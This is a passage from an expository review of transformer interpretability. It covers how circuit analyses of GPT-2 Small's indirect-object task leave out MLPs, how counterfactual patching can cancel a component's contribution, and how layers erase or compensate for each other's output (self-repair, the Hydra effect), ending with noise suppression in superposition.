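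Attention seems more linear than an MLP partly because researchers hold attention patterns fixed, even though the model computes them with softmax, which is nonlinear. An MLP with ReLU neurons also becomes linear for a given prompt if we fix which neurons are on, and RelP does something similar for GELU. But an MLP has many more values to fix. At the last position of a 20-token prompt, an attention layer in GPT-2 Small has 240 attention weights (12 heads × 20 tokens), while the MLP has 3,072 neurons.

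This number would be less of a problem if each neuron had one clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues had reasons to expect this, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage the model to give each feature its own neuron. But they struggled to form hypotheses about most neurons, except about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. Dunefsky and colleagues note that single neurons often respond to unrelated things, while directions with a clear meaning tend to combine a very large number of neurons. This is probably the strongest technical reason for leaving MLPs out, although the neurons for Othello patterns and subject-verb agreement show that it doesn't always apply.

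Researchers can avoid the problem by treating each MLP as a single component, but that explains little. By Geva and colleagues' parameter counts, an MLP in GPT-2 Small has 24 times as many parameters as one attention head. Finding that an MLP belongs to a circuit shows only that something among its 3,072 neurons matters. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) criticise circuit methods for treating heads and MLPs as indivisible. They split the weight matrices of each into perpendicular directions and learn which directions a task needs. For an MLP, they split the input and output matrices separately, which leaves the nonlinear step between them unexplained.

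### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The standard example of a heads-only circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*. Its prompts are sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

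A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers identified 26 heads in seven classes that carry out this procedure.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
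| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are disabled |

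The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) show that an attention pattern can reveal only part of what a head does. They attend to the second "John", but much of what they pass on is the position of the first "John", which earlier heads have recorded at the second. When the researchers reversed this position signal, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing the signal about the name itself lowered it only to 1.77.

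To test the whole circuit, the researchers kept the output of each of the 26 heads at the positions where it operates in the circuit and replaced all other head outputs with averages. The averages came from prompts with the same sentence structure but three different names. Averages over ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, because every such prompt repeats a name. The average logit difference fell to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

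Every MLP kept running during this test, recomputing its output from the current residual stream. Even the evidence about single heads involved an MLP. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers applied the heads' matrices to the residual stream after the first MLP, not to the raw embeddings.

They examined the MLPs themselves only briefly. The model could still do the task when they replaced any single MLP except the first with its average output. When they replaced all 11 later MLPs at once, the average logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that "John" now had the higher logit on average.

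### These heads suffice, given every MLP

Putting the results side by side shows what the 87% depends on.

| Heads running normally | MLPs running normally | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | All 12 | 3.56 |
| The 26 in the circuit | All 12 | 3.10 |
| All 144 | Only the first | −1.1 |

The test supports the claim that these 26 heads are nearly sufficient when every MLP is included. Without the later MLPs, even all 144 heads fail.

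The last row doesn't show which step of the task the MLPs perform. Replacing 11 MLPs at once changes the residual stream drastically, so later heads may fail only because their input is unlike what they normally receive. The small effects of removing single MLPs could mean that several do overlapping work, or that each contributes a little.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of how much a heads-only circuit can omit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies the previous word, "Nobel", to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If we keep this head, average out all the others and leave the MLPs running, the model still completes the phrase perfectly, so a circuit consisting of only that head would have a faithfulness of 100%. It would describe the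 routing correctly but leave out the association between "Nobel Peace" and "Prize", which is in the neuron.

Indirect object identification suits heads-only analysis because the answer is already in the prompt, and a head can copy it. In addition or factual recall, the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, so a heads-only circuit is likely to omit more of the important computation.

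Summaries of the circuit can easily omit that the researchers searched only among attention heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 calls the circuit "largely attention-driven". The circuit contains only heads because of that restriction, so its composition is not evidence that attention does most of the computation.

### Counterfactual prompts that cancel an MLP's contribution

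Scoring MLPs alongside heads doesn't fully solve the problem, because most methods measure a component by comparing two prompts. Suppose an MLP writes $s + d$ on the original prompt and $s + d'$ on the counterfactual, where *s* is the part they share. Patching changes its output by

$$(s + d') - (s + d) = d' - d .$$

The measurement doesn't capture the shared part, which stays in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it. For example, an MLP might raise the logit of every name by 5, with an extra 0.1 for "Mary" on the original prompt and for "John" on the counterfactual. Patching the MLP would change the logit difference by only 0.2, although the model might not produce a name without the 5. Zero ablation wouldn't reveal the 5 either if its effect is measured by logit difference.

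Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same effect with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts reveals components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country or that the sentence is about a political leader.

Heimersheim and Nanda also list counterfactuals for the indirect-object task that isolate different parts of the computation. Making Mary the giver changes the answer but keeps a repeated name, so it doesn't reveal components that detect only that some name is repeated. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition and does reveal them. Changing all the names reveals more, but still misses components that detect only that a name must come next. They recommend small changes when searching for a circuit and broad ones when testing it.

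The apparent importance of MLPs can change several-fold with the type of counterfactual. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using a version of Meng and colleagues' factual recall experiment with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They either corrupted the subject with random noise or replaced it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. The largest effect of restoring a group of neighbouring MLPs was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

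Cancellation could explain part of this gap, because noise also destroys what the two landmarks have in common. Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause, that noise breaks the model's usual mechanisms by putting it in a state that never normally occurs. On the indirect-object task, noise made one duplicate-token head appear harmful although the head normally helps. They therefore recommend replacing words instead of adding noise, but replacing words keeps the cancellation. The gap also reversed on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, where the effects of MLPs were more concentrated when the researchers replaced words than when they added noise.

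### Whether shared MLP computation belongs in a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* justifies its focus on heads by pointing out that only heads move information between positions, which the task requires. If the question is how "Mary" gets from the beginning of the sentence to the end, a heads-only circuit is a reasonable answer.

One can also argue that computation shared by all tasks shouldn't count as part of any particular one. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2, for example, strongly affects the output regardless of the task, and they set its effects aside when looking for where the model recalls facts. Listing it in every circuit would add little information, just as listing the embedding would.

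But a shared component can still decide particular answers. Suppose an MLP adds 1 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, so a circuit without it could match the model's average performance. When the heads contribute +3, the MLP doesn't change the answer, but when they contribute only +0.5, subtracting 1 reverses it. GPT-2 Small may also give wrong answers more often than the 99.3% figure suggests, since *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a run in which its accuracy was only 79.7%.

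The argument for leaving out MLPs because every task needs them also depends on whether the unit is a whole MLP or a single neuron. Li and Subramani's results imply that leaving out an MLP could leave out neurons that only one task needs.

### How far recent circuits include MLPs

Recent studies differ in whether they include MLPs. Yang and colleagues (2025) scored only heads, while the agreement circuit of Yao and colleagues (2026) combines one head with 18 neurons. *Same Task, Different Circuits* searched among heads and single neurons at specific positions in three vision-language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. It added the highest-scoring components until faithfulness exceeded 80%, which took an average of 7% of all components for text tasks and 15% for image tasks.

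Including neurons in this way doesn't explain them. Nearly all the components are neurons, so 7% of components is still tens of thousands of neurons in models of this size. The search also compares two prompts, so it gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active on both.

Other automated methods include MLPs but don't narrow down which ones matter. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compared three earlier methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small and found that none removed a single MLP. Those methods remove connections or individual weights, and the paper counted an MLP as removed only if it had lost every connection. A circuit that keeps all 12 MLPs by default gives no more information about their role than one that contains only heads.

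Haider and colleagues developed a method that removes components directly. It gives each component a mask *m* between 0 and 1 and computes its output as

$$h = m\,h_{\text{original}} + (1-m)\,h_{\text{counterfactual}} .$$

Training sets as many masks as possible to zero while preserving the model's answers. The resulting circuit kept half the MLPs and about 34 of the 144 heads, and was 95.8% accurate. In several layers, including 6, 8 and 11, it kept the MLP but no attention heads. The researchers conclude that MLPs dominate the computation for this task, which is the opposite of how the circuit is usually described.

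That conclusion may go too far. Two of the four S-inhibition heads in the original circuit are in layer 8, where the new circuit has no heads. Both circuits can perform the task, so performance alone doesn't show which one better describes the full model. The formula also reintroduces cancellation. If an MLP writes the same vector on both prompts, the mask doesn't change its output, so training can set *m* to zero without hurting performance. The MLP then counts as removed even though everything it writes is still in the residual stream.

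In larger models, the method removed a far greater share of the attention heads than of the MLPs. For the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1 8B, it removed 91% of the heads but only 9 of the 32 MLPs. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, late heads played similar roles to the name movers and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, while the early layers contributed mainly through their MLPs. The head classes from GPT-2 Small may therefore describe a real and recurring part of how models do this task, but one that relies heavily on computation by earlier MLPs.

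## How layers erase and compensate for each other's output

Components often cancel vectors that earlier ones wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some heads and MLPs may do this as a form of memory management, clearing vectors that later layers no longer need. Space in the stream is scarce because a model's components together have far more dimensions than the stream they share.

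Cancellation makes direct-path scores misleading and complicates ablation. Ablating a component may also stop later layers from cancelling its output, in which case the model's output changes less than the direct-path score predicts.

### A head whose output six other heads remove

Evidence of erasure came from GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers and a stream of 512 numbers. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, searched it for components whose output later disappears from the stream. To measure how much of a vector *b* is present in another vector *a*, they used the projection ratio

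$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} .$$

A ratio of 1 means that *a* contains all of *b*, and 0 means that it contains none. A negative ratio means that *a* points partly in the opposite direction. The clearest case was head 2 in layer 0, which they followed through 300 texts:

1. After the head writes its output, the ratio between the stream and that output is about 1. It stays near 1 until the end of layer 1.
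2. The attention heads of layer 2 then run, and the ratio drops to 0.12.
3. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to the original output. Together they remove a median of 90.7% of it.
4. To test whether the removal depends on the original output, the researchers subtracted that output from what the layer 2 heads copy and left the rest of the model alone. The ratio after layer 2 was now 0.91, so around 85% of the erasure in that layer is a response to the first head.

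Attention heads do the erasing here, so MLPs are not the only components that erase. The experiment shows heads writing and removing a vector, but it does not test two other parts of the memory-management idea, that other components use the vector in between and that later layers reuse the freed space.

Janiak and colleagues then measured how erasure affects direct logit attribution. They took the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 texts and scored both the layer 0 head and the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on it. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70. For each logit attributed to the layer 0 head, the erasing heads offset 0.61 on average.

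They also built four prompts on which direct logit attribution is misleading. Each one leads the model to predict a token whose unembedding vector happens to align with the output of the layer 0 head. For example, the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and "State" to "University" by 1.89 after "I went to university at Michigan". Direct logit attribution gives the head substantial credit on all four prompts. But the head's score stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text instead of the prompt. The same replacement drastically changed the scores of the heads that scored highest on each prompt.

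The head would therefore get credit for "bottom" even if the text had nothing to do with cupboards. This test alone doesn't prove the credit false, because a head could add a constant preference for "bottom" that does reach the logits. The evidence that it is false comes from the projection ratios, which show that most of the vector is gone after layer 2. The study covers one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure can make direct-path attribution misleading, but not how often this happens.

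### The Hydra effect

Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for part of the effect lost by ablating an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how this changed each later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction.

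McGrath and colleagues had expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as its direct effect suggested, because it should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. In most layers it did less. When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more than before. The Hydra effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several late MLPs that lowered the logit of the top prediction in the intact model also lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call these erasure MLPs.

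Across 1,209 prompts, the two responses together were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logits. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in what later layers did. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from erasure MLPs, so the image of new heads growing back fits the earlier layers better.

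"Interpretability in the Wild", the paper on the indirect-object circuit, had suggested that dropout might cause such redundancy, and Nanda suspected the same for Othello-GPT. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it.

### Measuring self-repair for single heads

Ablating a whole attention layer on one type of prompt is a drastic and narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

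$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For each head, Rushing and Nanda averaged this number over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. In every model family tested, the loss of many heads in later layers was partly repaired. But the results varied enormously between tokens. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, and for some heads the direct effect barely predicted the effect of ablation. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

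One cause is surprisingly simple. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no other head or MLP reads their output. Only the final normalisation can respond to their removal. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains. Writing *S* for the scale before ablation and *S′* for the scale after it, the change in the logit is

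$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the scale by about 2%, so that *S/S′* is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.2 to the original logit and increases the lost contribution to 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. As with direct-path scores, this compensation should be smaller for a logit difference.

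### Neurons that erase less

The late MLPs contribute to self-repair in a different way, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7*x*. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.7*x*, although no component has replaced the head's contribution.

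They looked for it in Pythia-160M by ablating a head just before the final MLP. For each token, they picked the neuron in that MLP whose change made up for most of the loss. That neuron's direct effect was usually negative in the intact model and less negative after the ablation. The MLP as a whole raised the correct logit, so its total effect would have hidden the erasure.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair on a given token. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons do this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly in ways that largely cancel out, so a short list of erasing neurons would describe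 only part of the layer's response.

### Telling compensation from erasure that stops

The number that measures self-repair can be the same whether a component replaces a lost contribution or merely stops subtracting. The table gives an example of each, in logits.

| | Erasure that stops | True compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Head, intact model | +3 | +3 |
| Later component, intact model | −2 | 0 |
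| Total, intact model | 1 | 3 |
| Later component, head ablated | 0 | +2 |
| Total, head ablated | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in the total | 1 | 1 |
| Self-repair | 2 | 2 |

In both cases the head's direct effect is 3 logits, ablating it lowers the logit by 1, and self-repair is 2. If self-repair occurs because later layers stop erasing the head's output, those layers were cancelling most of that output in the intact model, so the small ablation effect fairly measures the head's contribution and the direct effect overstates it. If later layers truly compensate for the missing head, the head does supply 3 logits in the intact model, and the ablation effect understates its contribution.

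Erasure also distorts the split between attention and MLPs. If the later component in the first column is an MLP, attention's net share is 300% and the MLP's is −200%. Much of the apparent opposition between the two could be MLPs removing part of what heads have written.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the two kinds of response on the indirect-object task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name, then divided the repair into the release of copy-suppression heads, the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from release, 0.51 from other components and about 0.14 from normalisation. The 0.51 isn't all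 true compensation, because it also includes any MLP that subtracts less than before.

The amount a model restores after ablation varies with its size. Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. Much of the difference comes from copy-suppression heads, which subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact small model and 0.2 in the large one, so ablation can remove far less suppression in the large model.

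The 12B model still shows true compensation. In a further test that removed 0.85 logits, the output fell by only 0.58. When the researchers also held the heads that had responded most at their original outputs, the output fell by 0.88. On this task, then, ablating a head is more likely to understate its direct contribution in a small model than in a large one. Whether that holds for other tasks is unknown.

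### Dormant backups and standing opposition

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are the best-known candidates for true compensation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three main name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

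Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model can't distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head, because neither ablation has any effect. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head twice, once with the main name movers present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. They score a ranking by how well it places the known backups above other heads, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Their method scored 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score was 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When they held the heads they had found at their original outputs, the logit difference fell sharply. They considered only attention heads, so their results don't show whether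 MLPs also contain dormant backups.

A later study disputes that anything new switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which appear to compensate were already opposing the ablated one in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers changed their activations gradually. They write the size of the signal as λ, where 1 is the normal activation, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. They then measured the contribution *E* of single directions in later heads and MLPs and found that it roughly follows a straight line:

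$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

The slope γ measures how a direction responds to the core neurons, and "own" is what the direction contributes independently of them. A direction with a negative slope is a "counterweight": it contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not be typical, because the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the response at values in between. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, perhaps because swapping a signal doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas deleting a component does.

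On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. This result and the account of dormant backups can both be right, though they seem to conflict. For example, a head that contributes 1 − λ logits contributes nothing in the intact model, where λ is 1, so it looks dormant. At λ = 0 it contributes 1 logit. Its slope is constant, so it opposes the core signal even in the intact model, where its constant contribution of 1 logit cancels that opposition. The straight lines are evidence against a backup that stays off until damage passes some threshold. The distinction in the table remains, because it depends on what a component contributes before the ablation and not on the slope of its response.

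### Why self-repair exists at all

Ordinary inputs never delete a head, so parameters that compensate for deleted heads would seem to serve no purpose. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and so makes models robust to this, but they have not tested the idea.

Self-repair could also be a by-product of a useful correction in the intact model. Gupta and colleagues measured the model's preference for the correct name after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, this preference rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. They suggest that late suppression in the small models reduces an overshoot, and that ablating a retrieval head leaves less overshoot to correct. Suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together during training, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. The size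 of the overshoot also depends on how one reads the intermediate layers.

Rushing and Nanda favour a broader idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each reduce the remaining error in the residual stream's provisional prediction. If one head doesn't do a job, a later head can do it instead. As evidence, they added three times a head's own output to its input in GPT-2 Medium, and the head's direct effect fell, as if the job were already done. Other heads' direct effects grew under the same treatment. Later layers also don't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads, so the hypothesis probably explains only some of what models do.

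### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

In many models, cancellation is a normal part of processing nearly every token. Patrawala and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) call this pattern the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism. They added up the outputs of a layer's heads and MLP at one position and compared the sum with what the next layer writes there. They used cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and negative for opposing ones.

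Across about 100,000 tokens, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of around −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or mildly aligned. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. This erasure is much weaker than the 90.7% in GELU-4L, but it occurs across many layers, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model.

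The opposition is too strong to be chance, because random vectors of 4,096 numbers have a similarity close to zero. Real layers use only some of the available directions, which could make chance similarities larger, so the researchers also compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on different tokens, where one can't be a response to the other. The average similarity was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The researchers count any similarity below −0.1, about three standard deviations below that average, as a correction.

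Splitting each layer into its two parts shows where the opposition comes from.

| Earlier output | Later attention | Later MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Aligned | Opposed |
| MLP | Opposed | Opposed |

MLPs oppose both the attention output just before them and the output of the previous layer's MLP, while attention opposes only the output of earlier MLPs. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the correcting, but that attention does some too.

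Corrections are more common at some tokens than at others. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a newline averaged 12.4 corrections and the word "sustainability" 7.6, while the marker that opens the text had none. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had many corrections. The researchers suggest that such tokens depend more on context, and corrections did increase by about one for every extra 1,000 tokens of preceding text. However, the evidence from single tokens is weaker than it looks. "Jul" had exactly 14 corrections in each of its 100 occurrences, presumably because it came from the same header at the top of all 100 documents.

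### Does one layer respond to the other?

Two layers could write opposing vectors because both respond to something earlier. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the vector *a* that layer *i* writes, giving layer *i* + 1 a stream containing (1 + α)*a* and varying α from −1 to 1. The next layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with the size of the contribution, so that layer is responding to the contribution itself. The opposition begins to weaken once α exceeds about 2.

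When the previous layer's contribution was removed entirely (α = −1), the similarity became positive, especially in early layers, which means that the next layer wrote part of what was missing. This looks like true compensation, and it lies on the same line as the correction, as expected if the next layer offsets changes in either direction. The researchers caution that removing a layer's output creates a residual stream that never occurs normally, so other repair mechanisms could be responsible.

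They then asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole contribution evenly or opposes only parts of it. The Jacobian *J* of a layer is a matrix that predicts how its output changes when its input changes slightly. Averaging *J* with its transpose gives a symmetric matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ (unrelated to the dose above). If the stream contains an extra vector Δ along one of these directions, the amount left along that direction after the layer is

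$$(1 + \lambda)\,\Delta .$$

An eigenvalue of −1 removes the vector completely, 0 leaves it alone, and 0.5 makes it half as large again.

For 50 cases with a correction, the researchers took the 50 directions along which the earlier layer's output was largest. The eigenvalues for these directions formed two clusters, one near −1 and the other near 0.5. In 50 cases without a correction, the eigenvalues formed a single cluster at 0. The next layer thus removes some parts of the earlier layer's output and strengthens others. These directions account for only a little over 15% of the output's variance, so it is less clear what happens to the rest.

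### When the pattern appears and where it is missing

In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, appeared by 21% and then grew stronger, so neither the architecture alone nor later fine-tuning produces it.

Normalisation may encourage this erasure. Heads and MLPs receive a rescaled stream without information about its original length, so one layer might write too much and the next might reduce it. But Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise in ways that should lessen this problem, and both still show the pattern strongly. Correcting for too much output would also mean shrinking it evenly, which doesn't fit the two clusters of eigenvalues.

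GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues point out that both apply dropout after their attention and MLP layers, but they didn't test whether dropout is the cause by training matching models with and without it. The absence in GPT-2 is awkward for circuit research, which has relied heavily on that model. GPT-2 still has some erasure, since its negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name that other heads promote. Steady opposition between neighbouring layers and late suppression of an answer are probably separate phenomena. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2025) places the suppression of irrelevant features in the last of four stages of computation, while the opposition between neighbouring layers is strongest earlier.

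### Opposing a vector is not yet correcting a mistake

Patrawala and colleagues offer a "propose-and-reject" interpretation, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. In a hypothetical example, a layer processing the token "202" in "1,808,202" might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the surrounding digits to remove the wrong two. They state that they have not tested this interpretation, and no experiment has identified what the removed directions represent.

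Calling this a "correction" assumes part of the interpretation. A negative similarity shows only that one vector opposes another. The earlier vector might have been correct and useful to a single layer, as in memory management, although it is puzzling that the model would clear it after one layer. The next layer might also move the information instead of deleting it. Making the Jacobian symmetric discards whatever the layer writes at right angles to the vector it removes, so the same information could reappear in another direction even when the eigenvalue is −1.

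To establish that a layer corrects mistakes, researchers would need to identify a candidate the layer rejects, block its removal and show that the model then makes the corresponding error. In the example, leaving "thousand" in the stream should make the model treat the number as thousands instead of millions.

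## How MLPs may suppress noise in representations

Some of what layers remove from the residual stream may be noise that superposition creates. Features with overlapping directions partly activate one another, so an absent feature can appear faintly present. A model that only stores features this way can tolerate some of these false activations. A model can also compute in superposition, using overlapping features to compute more new features than it has neurons. False activations are then harder to handle because each step can enlarge the errors from the last.

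### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a stream with only two dimensions stores three features, A, B and C, as vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. A neuron reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's vector. If only A is active, the readings are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.5 for C, although B and C are absent.

A neuron with a threshold can remove these false readings. Each feature gets a neuron that computes ReLU(reading − 0.6), and multiplying the result by 2.5 restores the signal to its original size.

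| Feature | Reading | After the threshold neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A (active) | 1 | 1 |
| B (absent) | 0.5 | 0 |
| C (absent) | −0.5 | 0 |

A ReLU without a threshold would remove only negative readings. The toy model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses a ReLU this way. The true values in that model are never negative, so any negative reading must be interference.

Thresholds work only when few features are active at once. The vectors for A and C sum to exactly the vector for B, so if A and C are both active, the neurons detect B alone. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions and much smaller overlaps, but interference from many active features can still add up.

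The threshold also doesn't correct errors in a feature that is active. If A's reading is 1.1 instead of 1, the neuron outputs 1.25, so the error grows. A second neuron with a threshold of 1 and an output weight of −2.5 would bring the total back to 1.

### How small errors grow

Errors can grow quickly when a model combines features. If two features are each either 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1$) detects whether both are active. If interference adds 0.1 to each input, the neuron outputs 1.1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.2 instead of 0 when only one feature is active, and 1.2 instead of 1 when both are. If the next layer combines a false 0.2 with a true 1.2 in the same way, the result is 0.4, and one layer later it is 0.8, almost as strong as a real feature.

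Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed networks that limit such errors. They first considered the task of detecting every pair of features that are active together. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In their design, each neuron instead takes input from a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are active. To check a pair, the next layer averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other features sometimes activate a few of these neurons, but the averaging dilutes their effect.

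Some error remains, and stacking such layers could make it grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer. This is an MLP that takes in features with interference of at most ε and returns them with interference of ε/*c*, where *c* is large. With half its layers used for correction, a network with *d* neurons per layer can emulate a deep system of logic gates with about $d^{1.5}$ features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. For *d* = 4,096, $d^{1.5}$ is about 262,000. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which few features are active.

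The proof shows that correction layers are enough to keep errors small in this design. It doesn't show that every network computing in superposition needs them, although later work often treats error correction as a requirement. The networks in the proof also have no attention heads, so it doesn't establish whether heads could do some of the correcting in a transformer. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take more than two values and many may not be sparse.

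Evidence that training produces such designs comes from very small networks. One test trains a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the trained network does this in superposition. Under the usual squared-error loss, it seems mostly to exploit a term that mixes the features, but a loss based on fourth powers leads to a solution that does compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that this solution resembles the random codes of Hänni and colleagues. It is not yet known whether deeper trained networks develop anything like that group's correction layers. Having fewer neurons than functions doesn't by itself prove that a network computes in superposition, because several mechanisms can handle more features than dimensions, as *The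 Ball and the Box* (2026) points out.

If MLPs in language models do suppress noise, direct-path attribution would mostly miss this contribution. An MLP that cancels a false reading of B may write almost nothing along A's direction, even if a later layer would otherwise have confused the two. Interference also changes from prompt to prompt, so the corrections may average out over a dataset and go undetected in a circuit analysis.

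### Activation plateaus

Researchers can't measure interference directly in a language model, because they don't have a complete list of its features. But they can test whether small disturbances to the residual stream have little effect after later layers have processed them, as they should if the model corrects errors. A region of activation space where small changes barely affect the output is called an activation plateau.

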